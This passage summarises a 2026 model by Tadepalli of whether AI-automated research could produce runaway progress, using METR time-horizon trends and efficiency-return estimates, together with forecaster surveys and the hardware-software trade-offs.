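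*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes a different approach and reaches a similarly uncertain result. In its model, runaway progress requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. The computing power needed to run each AI researcher must also fall quickly enough that a fixed stock of chips can run more and more of them. Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes over tasks using METR's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023, which looks fast enough.

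The fall in running costs is much closer to the threshold. Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything above 2 would be enough. Estimates for other software fall both above and below that threshold, which equals one doubling in efficiency per doubling of research effort. Efficiency doubles about 0.8 times for chess programs, 1.2 to 1.3 times for image recognition and 1.9 times in another study of language models.

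Tadepalli ran the model with 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and 49% of them produced runaway progress. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the input ranges come from sparse, mostly historical data. The rate of efficiency progress affected the result more than all the other inputs combined. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, so it probably makes runaway progress look easier than it would be.

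Forecasters have been more sceptical. In August 2025 METR published a survey on whether effective computing would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave it 8%.

Software could compensate for slower chips without runaway growth. If hardware improved 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold, it would be about nine times behind after ten years. A single tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, beyond what developers would have achieved anyway, would make up for that if it worked on their existing computers.
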